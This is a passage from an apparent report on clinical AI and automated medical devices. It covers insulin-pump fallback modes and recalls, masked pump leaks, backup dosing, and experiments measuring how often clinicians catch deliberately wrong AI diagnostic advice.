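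CoDoC's estimates can also go out of date, and this is hard to notice. Once the program decides all the low-score cases alone, clinicians stop reading them, so the hospital no longer learns whether the program or the clinician would have been right.

### Confident mistakes on clear images

None of these methods can reliably catch a program that makes a confident mistake on a sharp image. In 2018, IDx-DR cleared 25 patients who had the disease, more than the ten whom its quality check would have sent to a specialist. Even with a perfect check for blur, it would still have cleared all 25, unless their photographs were worse than they seemed. CoDoC has the same problem, because a confident mistake falls in the range of scores where the program has usually been right and CoDoC accepts its answer. The mammograms from Aberdeen's upgraded machines were also readable to people. A conformal check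 like COMPOSER's might catch a few more cases, but only among patients whose data look unusual.

A photograph sometimes lacks the evidence needed for a diagnosis. For example, diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, which a flat photograph shows poorly. In the IDx-DR trial, cross-sectional scans found this swelling in 19 patients. The Wisconsin experts had recognised it in only six of them, despite working from better photographs than IDx-DR used. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, presumably often because of other damage in the same eye.

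*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports on a program tested in Indian public clinics. The program's quality check passed 99.5% of 686 eyes, a rate that would look like a strength to a buyer. But human graders found 50 of the eyes unreadable, 21 of them with cataracts, and the check had stopped only four. The program also detected only 26.5% of the cases of swelling at the centre of the retina.

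Radiologists read chest X-rays with the patient's history at hand. Plesner told AuntMinnie that this was probably why the program's mistakes were, on average, potentially more serious than theirs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. They propose letting the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's reading of any X-ray the program has cleared.

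They also suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the cleared X-rays. English researchers evaluated a similar arrangement for eye screening, in which people checked every positive result and a random 10% of the negatives, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). Random re-reading is useful for measuring the error rate but is a poor way to find the patients the program missed. At the middle threshold in the Danish study, the program cleared 356 X-rays, 12 of them abnormal. A 10% sample would contain about 36 X-rays, about one of them abnormal, and the other 11 patients with abnormal X-rays would receive a normal report.

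## Automated insulin delivery and the switch to manual mode

A chest X-ray that ChestLink does not clear can wait for a radiologist, but people with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin. They make almost none of this hormone, which lets the body use glucose. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause a seizure or coma, and too little for even a few hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An automated pump that detects a problem therefore has to keep delivering insulin or hand control to the wearer, who may be asleep or a young child.

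### Sensor, controller and pump

A closed-loop device measures the patient and automatically adjusts treatment in response. In diabetes, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The pump supplies a steady background flow (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses). Most systems are "hybrid", which according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* means the user still has to program a bolus for each meal.

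The first hybrid system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, released in 2016. It uses proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard engineering method also found in ovens and cruise control. In its textbook form, with e as the gap between measured and target glucose, the rate of delivery is

u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·(de/dt)

The first term responds to how high glucose is, the second to how long it has been high, and the third to how fast it is changing. If glucose is 60 mg/dL above target but falling quickly, the third term is negative and reduces the dose. According to *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* (Ozer, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), the pump also accounts for insulin it has already given, and recalculates a cap on basal delivery every 24 hours from the wearer's total daily dose.

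Like many other insulin controllers, this one does not use machine learning. This report includes them with clinical AI because they make treatment decisions without waiting for a person, and because researchers and manufacturers have documented their fallback unusually well.

### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding advice on automated insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The agency distinguishes controllers based on a mathematical model of the body, on clinical rules, or on machine learning. It gives no specific recommendations for machine-learning controllers and asks their makers to discuss the design and test plan with it.

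The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. For example, if the sensor of a drug-delivery device comes loose, the device can keep delivering the drug at a preset rate and alert the user. The alert should show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, and how much drug the patient has received. The device must not interfere with a person trying to take over.

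Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it starts automatic treatment, such as a recent glucose reading. Exit criteria are the information it gives the user about the patient and its own status when automatic treatment ends. Both help to prevent mode confusion, in which the user is wrong about which mode the device is in. A user who believes a pump is still responding to glucose may go to bed when she should be checking her glucose herself. The risk also exists when automatic control resumes. The device should then prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that it does not exceed a safe total.

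The FDA also warns that a controller can hide a patient's decline. If it keeps a measurement normal by steadily increasing the dose, the alarm on that measurement never sounds. The device should therefore show current and past doses, and should warn the user when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

When a fallback needs a person to act, the FDA wants manufacturers to consider reaction time, access to the controls and training, and then test whether users can do what the fallback requires. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The agency accepts simulated tests but notes that some errors appear only in real use, so it asks for data on how people respond to faults during clinical studies. It also suggests letting trainees experience failed automation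 and missed warnings in practice sessions.

### From Auto Mode to manual mode on the MiniMed 670G

The 670G has an intermediate step, Safe Basal, between automatic and manual delivery. In Auto Mode, the pump adjusts basal insulin every five minutes. In Safe Basal, it ignores current sensor readings and delivers a constant rate calculated from the wearer's past insulin use. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists the conditions that trigger the switch to this mode.

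| Condition | Limit | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery at its minimum | 2½ hours | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| Delivery at its maximum | 4 hours | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| Sensor may be reading too low | Pump's own estimate | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| Fingerstick and sensor disagree | 35% or more | Enter another reading or calibrate |
| No sensor data | More than 5 minutes | Nothing if the signal returns, otherwise restore or calibrate the sensor |

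A fingerstick reading comes from a drop of blood tested in a separate meter, so it provides a check on the sensor. If the sensor shows 100 mg/dL, for instance, a fingerstick of 135 or more triggers Safe Basal. If the user doesn't resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode and follows a basal schedule that the user or clinic programmed earlier.

The system skips the intermediate step under some conditions. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* lists blocked insulin flow and prolonged high glucose, which Ozer and colleagues define as above 300 mg/dL for one hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours.

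Suppose a boy eats lunch at noon without programming a bolus, and by 12:30 the pump is delivering basal insulin at its maximum rate. If his glucose stays at about 240 mg/dL, the pump enters Safe Basal at 4:30 and prompts for a fingerstick. If nobody responds, it enters manual mode at 6:00. If his glucose had risen above 300 mg/dL and stayed there for an hour, the pump would have left Auto Mode at that point.

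The constant rate is a compromise. It protects the boy if the sensor is reading falsely high, because continuing at the maximum could then cause a dangerous low. But if his glucose really is high, it probably gives him less insulin while he still needs more. After a long period at minimum delivery, a constant rate may instead add insulin when glucose really is low. The pump prompts for a fingerstick because it cannot distinguish these cases without one.

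Two details of the handover look weak. Safe Basal counts as part of Auto Mode, and the screen still shows the Auto Mode shield, but with a white outline. The pump alerts the user by default when it needs a fingerstick, but a user who turns that alert off could easily miss that the pump has stopped responding to the sensor.

The second weakness concerns low glucose. In manual mode, the 670G can suspend insulin when glucose is low or about to be, but Medtronic tells users who want this protection to turn it on in a settings screen after the pump exits Auto Mode. A wearer who acknowledges an alarm at three in the morning and goes back to sleep may therefore have neither automatic insulin adjustment nor automatic suspension. The pump would have been safer if it turned on suspension by itself.

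The manual settings can also be out of date. Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, advise clinics to review them regularly, because the pump relies on them after every exit from Auto Mode. They add that young people generally need mealtime doses about 15% larger in Auto Mode than in manual mode. In a Qatari study of the 670G, the median setting changed from one unit of insulin per 15 grams of carbohydrate to one per 12, which raises the dose for a 60-gram meal from four units to five. If the stronger setting stays in place after an exit, the child may get too much insulin with the next meal.

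### Exits and declining use

The Qatari study, *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020), followed 30 children who had never used a pump. Each family attended five two-hour training sessions, and the children then used manual mode for three days before starting Auto Mode.

| Exits per child per week | First two weeks | Third month |
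|---|---|---|
| Missing calibration | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| High glucose | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Maximum delivery | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Other causes (by subtraction) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 8.4 | 4.2 |

The three leading causes accounted for the entire decrease. Families had probably learned to calibrate on time, and the clinic had strengthened the mealtime doses. All 30 children completed the three months, and by the end they typically spent about 90% of their time in Auto Mode. But the study had no control group, and all the families had agreed to intensive training and either had insurance or could pay for the system.

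Results were less encouraging at a public children's hospital in Perth, Australia, where Vijayanand and colleagues reviewed 71 children who started Auto Mode. Among the 52 with enough data, average time in Auto Mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 69% after three months and 63% after six months. Ten of the 71 children (14%) stopped using the system. When the clinic asked families what they liked least, 12 of 38 named frequent exits and 10 named alarms that disturbed their sleep. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months.

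Motivated adults also spent much of their time in manual mode. Ozer and colleagues accepted only 670G users who were willing to stay in Auto Mode at least 80% of the time, but the 37 people they analysed spent about 68% of the time in it. The pumps recorded 1,194 exits during the trial. High glucose caused 30% of them, and the limits on minimum and maximum delivery caused another 28%. Users turned Auto Mode off themselves in 14% of cases, and most of the remaining causes were unidentified. Each person used two kinds of insulin in turn, and high glucose caused 142 exits with the faster one and 217 with the other. The number of exits therefore seems to depend on the drug as well as the software.

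Most of these exits probably did not involve a broken device. Vijayanand and colleagues note that very high glucose usually follows a missed mealtime bolus. A limit on high glucose or maximum delivery therefore produces many false alarms when used to detect faults, and each one gives the wearer more work.

### Fewer exits with a later algorithm

Medtronic designed its next algorithm partly to reduce exits to manual mode. It adds automatic correction boluses, as often as every five minutes, to the automatic basal insulin. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues tested it for about three months on 157 people aged 14 to 75, using 670G pumps with the new software (*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, 2022).

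Participants spent 94.9% of their time in closed loop and had 1.2 exits a week. The most common causes were users turning the automation off, missing calibrations and expired sensors. High glucose and delivery limits were no longer among the top three, perhaps because the correction boluses brought glucose down before the pump reached its limits. About a quarter of exits happened between midnight and 6 a.m., so they were no rarer at night than during the rest of the day. Nobody had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis during those three months.

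This trial also had no control group, and its participants were likely to do well because just over half already used a hybrid closed loop and the investigators excluded people who had recently had ketoacidosis or severe low glucose. The fall from 4.2 exits a week in Qatar to 1.2 therefore overstates what the software alone achieved. The FLAIR study gives better evidence because it compared the new algorithm directly with the 670G's. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, young people in the study spent more time in the target range with the new algorithm, had about the same amount of low glucose, and received fewer alerts.

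The Perth figures give a rough idea of what exits and abandonment cost. Let c be the share of time in closed loop, A the percentage of that time with glucose in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL), and M the equivalent percentage in manual mode. The overall time in range is

R = cA + (1 − c)M

The Perth children's glucose was in range 59.8% of the time before they started Auto Mode and 65.6% after six months, when they were using it 63% of the time. If manual mode worked as well as before, their glucose was in range about 69% of the time in Auto Mode. Using Auto Mode 95% of the time would then raise the overall figure to about 68.5%, or roughly 40 more minutes in range each day. A less cautious algorithm that people used 95% of the time could therefore keep glucose in range three percentage points less of the time while running and still match the cautious one's overall result at 63% use.

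This calculation supports reducing exits, but average time in range is a poor measure of rare faults. A sensor that reads falsely high, or tubing that leaks, may affect few people and still kill one of them. If a designer removes the four-hour limit on maximum delivery because reaching it usually means the user forgot a bolus, the pump also loses one of its few ways to detect that insulin is not reaching the body. It is better to make the checks easier for users to complete. For example, a sensor that needs no routine calibration would eliminate the most common cause of exits in Qatar without loosening any limit on dose.

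### A false fault on the Tandem Mobi

The Tandem Mobi is a small insulin pump that people operate from a phone. It alerts the wearer with sounds and a vibration motor, and its software periodically checks the electric current through that motor. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) reports that some software versions could wrongly detect a failure of this motor. The pump then displayed "Malfunction 12", stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app.

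The motor only makes the pump vibrate, and a different mechanism delivers the insulin. By November 4, 2025, Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. MedTech Dive reported that more than 17,700 pumps were affected. The FDA classified the recall as the most serious type. Tandem told users to install new software and keep another means of taking insulin ready, but it did not take the pumps back.

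The Mobi could still make sounds, so even with a real vibration fault it could have warned its wearer while continuing to deliver insulin. That would have been a more proportionate response than stopping, although there is some reason to stop a pump that cannot alert its wearer at all, since a later blockage might go unnoticed. The false alarm interrupted treatment, which is what the alerts are meant to warn about. It also cut the sensor link, so the wearer lost the readings needed to manage by hand. Similarly, in the MiWaves trial, one memory shortage disabled both the algorithm and its fallback.

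Another FDA notice, also titled *Insulin Pump Correction*, concerns a different Tandem pump, the t:slim X2. In this case, part of the alarm system really was defective. Some of the pumps had faulty speaker wiring, which could cause a malfunction that stopped insulin delivery.

False alarms add up in a pump's self-tests just as they do in repeated checks of a recall rate. Suppose a pump tests a part every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and one test in 100,000, at random, gives a false alarm that stops the pump. Each pump then has an 8.4% chance of a false stop within a year. Among 17,700 pumps, that would be about 1,500 false stops. If the part really fails in one pump in 1,000 each year, about 18 stops would be genuine, so about 99% of stops would be false. These figures are hypothetical, and the FDA notice does not give the Mobi's actual rate.

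Requiring a second failed test before the pump stops would eliminate nearly all of these false alarms if the errors were random. It would help much less if the software consistently misread a normal current, because the second test would repeat the mistake. The response to a failed test therefore matters as much as the test's accuracy. A pump has to stop at once if it may be delivering far too much insulin, but it can wait if the fault is in a vibration motor.

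### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the true level. The Mobi's wearers got an alarm, but a false low looks like any other low reading, so the failure is silent unless someone compares the reading with another measurement.

FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of January 7, 2026. It describes the danger as people responding to a low reading by eating extra carbohydrate, or skipping or delaying insulin, when their glucose is already normal or high. These sensors can also connect to automated pumps, but the notice does not attribute any of the injuries or deaths to automated delivery.

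A pump that received such readings could make a similar mistake. If true glucose were 200 mg/dL and the sensor showed 100, the controller would calculate a dose for 100. Glucose would rise, and the controller would keep giving too little insulin as long as the readings stayed low. Better control software alone could not fix this, because the formula would be working correctly on a wrong number.

The 670G, which uses a different sensor, has three checks that could catch this kind of error: the limit on minimum delivery, the pump's own estimate that the sensor is under-reading, and the comparison with a fingerstick. The first two only prompt the user to take a fingerstick, so all three depend on a measurement from outside the loop. Routine calibration also supplies such a measurement. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the 670G's sensor needs calibration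 two to four times a day. Families in Qatar failed to do this more often than any other task. Newer sensors don't need calibration, which spares users the chore but also removes a regular check on the sensor.

The FDA advises people to use a blood glucose meter when sensor readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. This sensible advice relies on the person noticing a mismatch. High glucose may cause no obvious symptoms at first, and someone who has trusted a sensor for months has little reason to doubt it. An occasional fingerstick when nothing seems wrong would catch errors that symptoms don't reveal.

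### A leak that the controller can hide

The Omnipod 5 is a tubeless pump, or "pod", that sticks to the skin. In March 2026 its maker, Insulet, recalled pods that could have a small tear in their internal tubing, which could let insulin leak into the pod instead of entering the body. The company added more lots in April. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) gives the total as 1,240,115 pods, though only some had the defect. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by April 17, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026).

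A leak could lead to two warnings, though neither detected the leak directly. If enough insulin reached the electronics to cause a short circuit, the pod sounded a hazard alarm and stopped. If glucose stayed high despite the maximum automatic dose, the system could show an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert, with instructions to check glucose and look for a problem. Because FDA describes this alert as a response to persistent high glucose and to the delivery limit, a missed meal bolus or an illness could presumably set it off as well, and the user would still have to work out the cause.

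A smaller leak might trigger neither warning, because the controller would compensate for it. If a person needs r units of insulin an hour and a share L leaks away, the pump has to deliver r/(1 − L). The controller can make up for the loss as long as this does not exceed the maximum rate u_max, which means that

L ≤ 1 − r/u_max

If a patient needs one unit of basal insulin an hour and the controller can deliver up to two, it could compensate for a leak of up to half the basal insulin. Glucose would look normal between meals while the pump delivered up to twice the usual amount, which would mask the leak. The FDA warned about this kind of masking in 2023. The leak would be easier to notice at mealtimes, when half of a large bolus would also be lost.

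A monitor could look for this pattern by comparing recent insulin use with the wearer's own baseline. Someone who usually needs 40 units a day and suddenly needs 55 may be ill, have eaten more, or have a leaking pod. A useful alert would therefore suggest replacing the pod before giving repeated corrections, then checking whether glucose responds. The alert would come late for someone who used several defective pods in a row, because the higher dose would start to look normal.

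The software would presumably count leaked insulin as delivered, so a doctor reading the pump's log would see a large dose and might wrongly conclude that the patient had become resistant to insulin. The FDA told users not to rely only on alarms, and to replace any pod from an affected lot even if it seemed to work.

### Unwell patients in British hospitals

An insulin pump that is working correctly can still be the wrong treatment when its wearer falls ill. Infection, steroid drugs, vomiting and tube feeding can change insulin needs from one day to the next. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* (Avari, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) summarises British guidelines that recommend switching closed-loop systems to manual mode in patients who are unwell. The patient and the diabetes team can then adjust basal rates and other settings themselves.

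Manual mode is suitable only for patients who are well enough to manage a pump. If a patient is confused, unconscious or acutely ill, or has ketoacidosis, staff should remove the pump and give insulin by drip or injection. Poor blood flow during ketoacidosis makes absorption from a pump unreliable, even when the settings are correct. An otherwise well patient who comes in for a short planned procedure may be able to stay in closed loop. Others may do so only under specific guidance from the diabetes team.

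The evidence behind this advice is limited. Avari and colleagues cite small randomized trials in which hospital patients with type 2 diabetes spent more time in the target glucose range with closed-loop delivery, with no increase in low glucose. Those trials do not show what happens to an acutely ill person with type 1 diabetes, and few ward staff know the devices. Caution is reasonable, but manual mode also has risks, because somebody must recalculate the settings when the usual ones no longer fit.

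A diabetes specialist who knows the technology may also be hard to find outside normal weekday hours. The guideline group surveyed 42 organisations that run 104 British hospitals. All of them had such specialists during those hours, but only 64% had them on weekday evenings and nights, and 54% at weekends. Just under two thirds had a policy for pumps or closed loops. A hospital without specialist cover at night may do better to change an unwell patient to injections or a drip before the specialists go home than to leave the pump in manual mode until morning.

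### What a usable backup requires

Pump users normally take no long-acting insulin, so they have little insulin in reserve when delivery stops. Avari and colleagues advise starting another source of insulin within an hour. Pump companies can typically supply a replacement within 24 hours, which is too long to wait without insulin, so users need a backup. It should include insulin pens and needles, a blood glucose meter that works without the pump, and a way to test for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. The wearer must keep these supplies within reach and replace the insulin before it expires.

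She also needs to know her doses. The guidelines start from the average amount the pump has delivered each day. For a person who uses 48 units a day, the calculation is

long-acting insulin = 48 × 0.5 = 24 units a day

mealtime insulin = (48 × 0.5)/3 = 8 units per meal

They then cut the mealtime dose by about 30%, to 6 units, to reduce the risk of low glucose. The total is 42 units, somewhat less than the pump was giving. Clinicians start from this total and adjust it according to the patient's readings.

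If nobody knows the pump's daily total, staff can estimate it as half a unit per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person that gives 35 units, over a quarter less than 48 units, so a written record of the total is useful. The Omnipod 5 may not show a pattern of basal rates that staff could copy into another pump, but it reports the total insulin given each day. If the pod leaks, though, the reported total could be too high.

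Patients need practice at manual dosing as much as they need backup equipment. Someone who has relied on automation for years may have forgotten how to calculate an insulin dose, just as clinicians can lose skills they no longer use. At a routine visit, a clinic could ask patients to show what they would do if the pump stopped that night, which would test the backup more thoroughly than asking whether they own an insulin pen.

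Returning to the pump also needs a plan. Long-acting insulin can keep working for a day or so after an injection, and a pump that restarts at its usual rate adds to it. The British guidelines suggest that the patient may need to run the pump at a lower basal rate, for example 70% of normal, for 12 to 24 hours, with extra glucose checks. An automatic controller has no record of the injection unless somebody enters it, and will respond only once the extra insulin starts to lower the patient's glucose.

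## Clinicians as the safeguard against wrong AI advice

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis often has only her own judgement and the scan or notes that the AI has already assessed, whereas a person who doubts a glucose sensor can prick a finger to get a second measurement. Hospitals rely on doctors' judgement to catch the AI's mistakes, but it is hard to measure how often doctors catch them in ordinary practice, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. To measure this, researchers have inserted errors on purpose.

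### Experiments with deliberate errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was a real new product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale, on which a higher category generally means stronger suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

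| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers still chose the right category about 2.4 times on average, and very experienced readers about 5.5 times. Readers may have rejected the suggestions somewhat more often than this, since they could reject one wrong category and choose another wrong one. The gap between the columns may also partly reflect right suggestions helping readers, as well as wrong ones misleading them.

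In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers of varying experience looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the mark and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Experience evidently helps, but nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and wrong AI advice did sway the experts in the mammography study.

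Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether an explanation helps clinicians recognise a bad model. Several hundred clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline, and six came with AI predictions, some of them from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw an explanation, which showed the image areas behind each prediction.

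Sound AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it. The explanations should have exposed the bias. For patients over 80, for instance, they showed that the model relied on low bone density, which is unrelated to why a patient cannot breathe. But according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the "serious decline" in their performance.

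Language models pose a further difficulty because their wrong diagnoses read as fluently as their right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

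Physicians' mean score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when three of the six recommendations were faulty, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the mixed set. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The averages probably understate the effect of a faulty recommendation because they include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups performed equally on those cases, the difference on the other three would have averaged 28 points.

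The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether physicians given partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group. The training may have helped, but it did not make the physicians reliable at catching errors.

The AI advice in all these experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would accept. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the figures from the mammography study do not apply directly to clinical work, partly for this reason. It is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate how often clinicians miss errors in practice. Frequent errors might make participants suspicious, in which case clinicians would miss even more of a good system's rare errors. But participants also know that no real patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully than they would at work.

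### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A clinician with an AI adviser can make a mistake by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. Hospitals can easily count how often staff override a system, but the total includes both successful corrections and new mistakes. The following figures are invented. Each clinic receives 1,000 recommendations, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, while rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one.

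| Clinic | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 10% | 20 |
| B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 180 |
| C | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 50% | 100 |
| D | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 50% | 500 |

Clinics A and B have the same override rate, but B makes nine times as many wrong decisions. B's staff are no better than chance at choosing which advice to reject, and the clinic would make fewer wrong decisions (100) if they accepted all of it. Clinics C and D also share an override rate, which is high. At C it reflects good judgement about a bad system, whereas D's staff reject half of a good system's advice.

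The low response to the Epic sepsis alerts can be read in the same way. Most of the alerts were false alarms, so a nurse could ignore most of them without being negligent, as long as the ones she ignored were false.

Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, a the share of wrong advice that clinicians correct, and b the share of right advice that they replace with a mistake. The share of wrong decisions is then

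w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b

Without a check it would be w, so checking reduces errors only if

wa > (1 − w)b

Suppose clinicians correct half of all wrong advice. If 10% of the advice is wrong, their checking reduces errors overall as long as they wrongly change less than about 5.6% of the correct advice. If only 1% is wrong, that limit drops to about 0.5%. Clinicians who reduce errors with a mediocre system can therefore add errors with a better one, even if they check in the same way. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A hospital might reasonably accept several needless scans to avoid one missed cancer.

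The mammography experiment can be used to estimate roughly how accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones together affected accuracy. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose another category 20.3% of the time, and very experienced ones 17.7%. Counting both mistakes, overall accuracy across the 40 test mammograms was about 62% for the inexperienced, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced group did better, by about one percentage point. However, radiologists often differ by one BI-RADS category, and some of these disagreements would not have changed what happened to the patient.

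*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes an August 2026 *JAMA* essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened results where the AI was better. They give two reasons, the loss of unaided skill and algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to distrust a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

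The essay also cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists working on 302 of those cases did so 15.9% of the time. Newer models are stronger, so the premise already holds for some written diagnostic tasks. It is less clear how far it holds on a ward, where someone has to examine the patient and decide what to include in the case description. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. Two of its authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the medical AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

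The party that is less accurate on average can still do better on some cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with a model that looks for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, on chest X-rays. The model was more accurate on easy images and physicians on difficult ones. The best arrangement, which beat either alone, had the model read each X-ray first and pass it to a physician when it was uncertain. Physicians therefore added value by deciding different cases from the model, as they do in CoDoC. The meta-analysis is more a warning against having a person second-guess every answer than against human involvement in general.

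### Whether clinicians can be the failsafe

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) opens with a case in which an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing is therefore easier for her, even when she is fairly sure the AI is wrong.

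The article notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. It objects that this makes clinicians ultimately responsible for the safety of systems whose workings they cannot see, when caring for patients already takes them to the limits of their time and attention. This shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and gives patients an unreliable failsafe.

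Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against depending on clinicians to stay watchful. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared this reliance to a soccer team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the worst outcome as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

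In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), Brown and Yamoah discuss software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce, and that can operate without a trained reader on site. Patients do not learn that an AI assessed their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result before staff send them home or for more tests. If the software clears someone who has active tuberculosis, that person goes untreated and can infect others. Brown and Yamoah therefore want human override built into every such system as a structural requirement.

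The experiments support the *BMJ* article's central point. A failsafe has to work nearly every time, and very experienced radiologists reached the right category in only 45% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Under the inequality above, correcting that share of errors is still worthwhile if the AI is wrong fairly often and clinicians seldom change its right answers to wrong ones. No reading test can confirm or refute the claim about responsibility, because it concerns how institutions assign blame.

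These experiments also did not test what Brown and Yamoah ask for. The radiologists saw a suggestion next to every image and had no reason to doubt any one of them in particular. A clinician who reviews a case at a patient's request knows that someone has a doubt, and she can examine the case before looking at the AI's answer. Such a review might well catch more errors, but this needs testing. The argument for such reviews also does not depend entirely on accuracy. If the software wrongly clears a man of tuberculosis and he keeps coughing, someone must have the authority to reopen his case, even if people make more mistakes than the software on average.

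However, most people who need a review will not use their right to one, because people seldom seek a second opinion after a reassuring result. Review also requires clinicians, and the Tanzanian clinics use the software because they have too few. A service could focus its few reviewers on patients whose symptoms persist. This would give some protection, but the software would still need to be accurate enough to work largely unchecked.

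Both doctors and patients want a person in charge. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, cited in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites another survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. These preferences are a good reason to keep clinicians in charge, but they do not make clinicians better at catching wrong advice.

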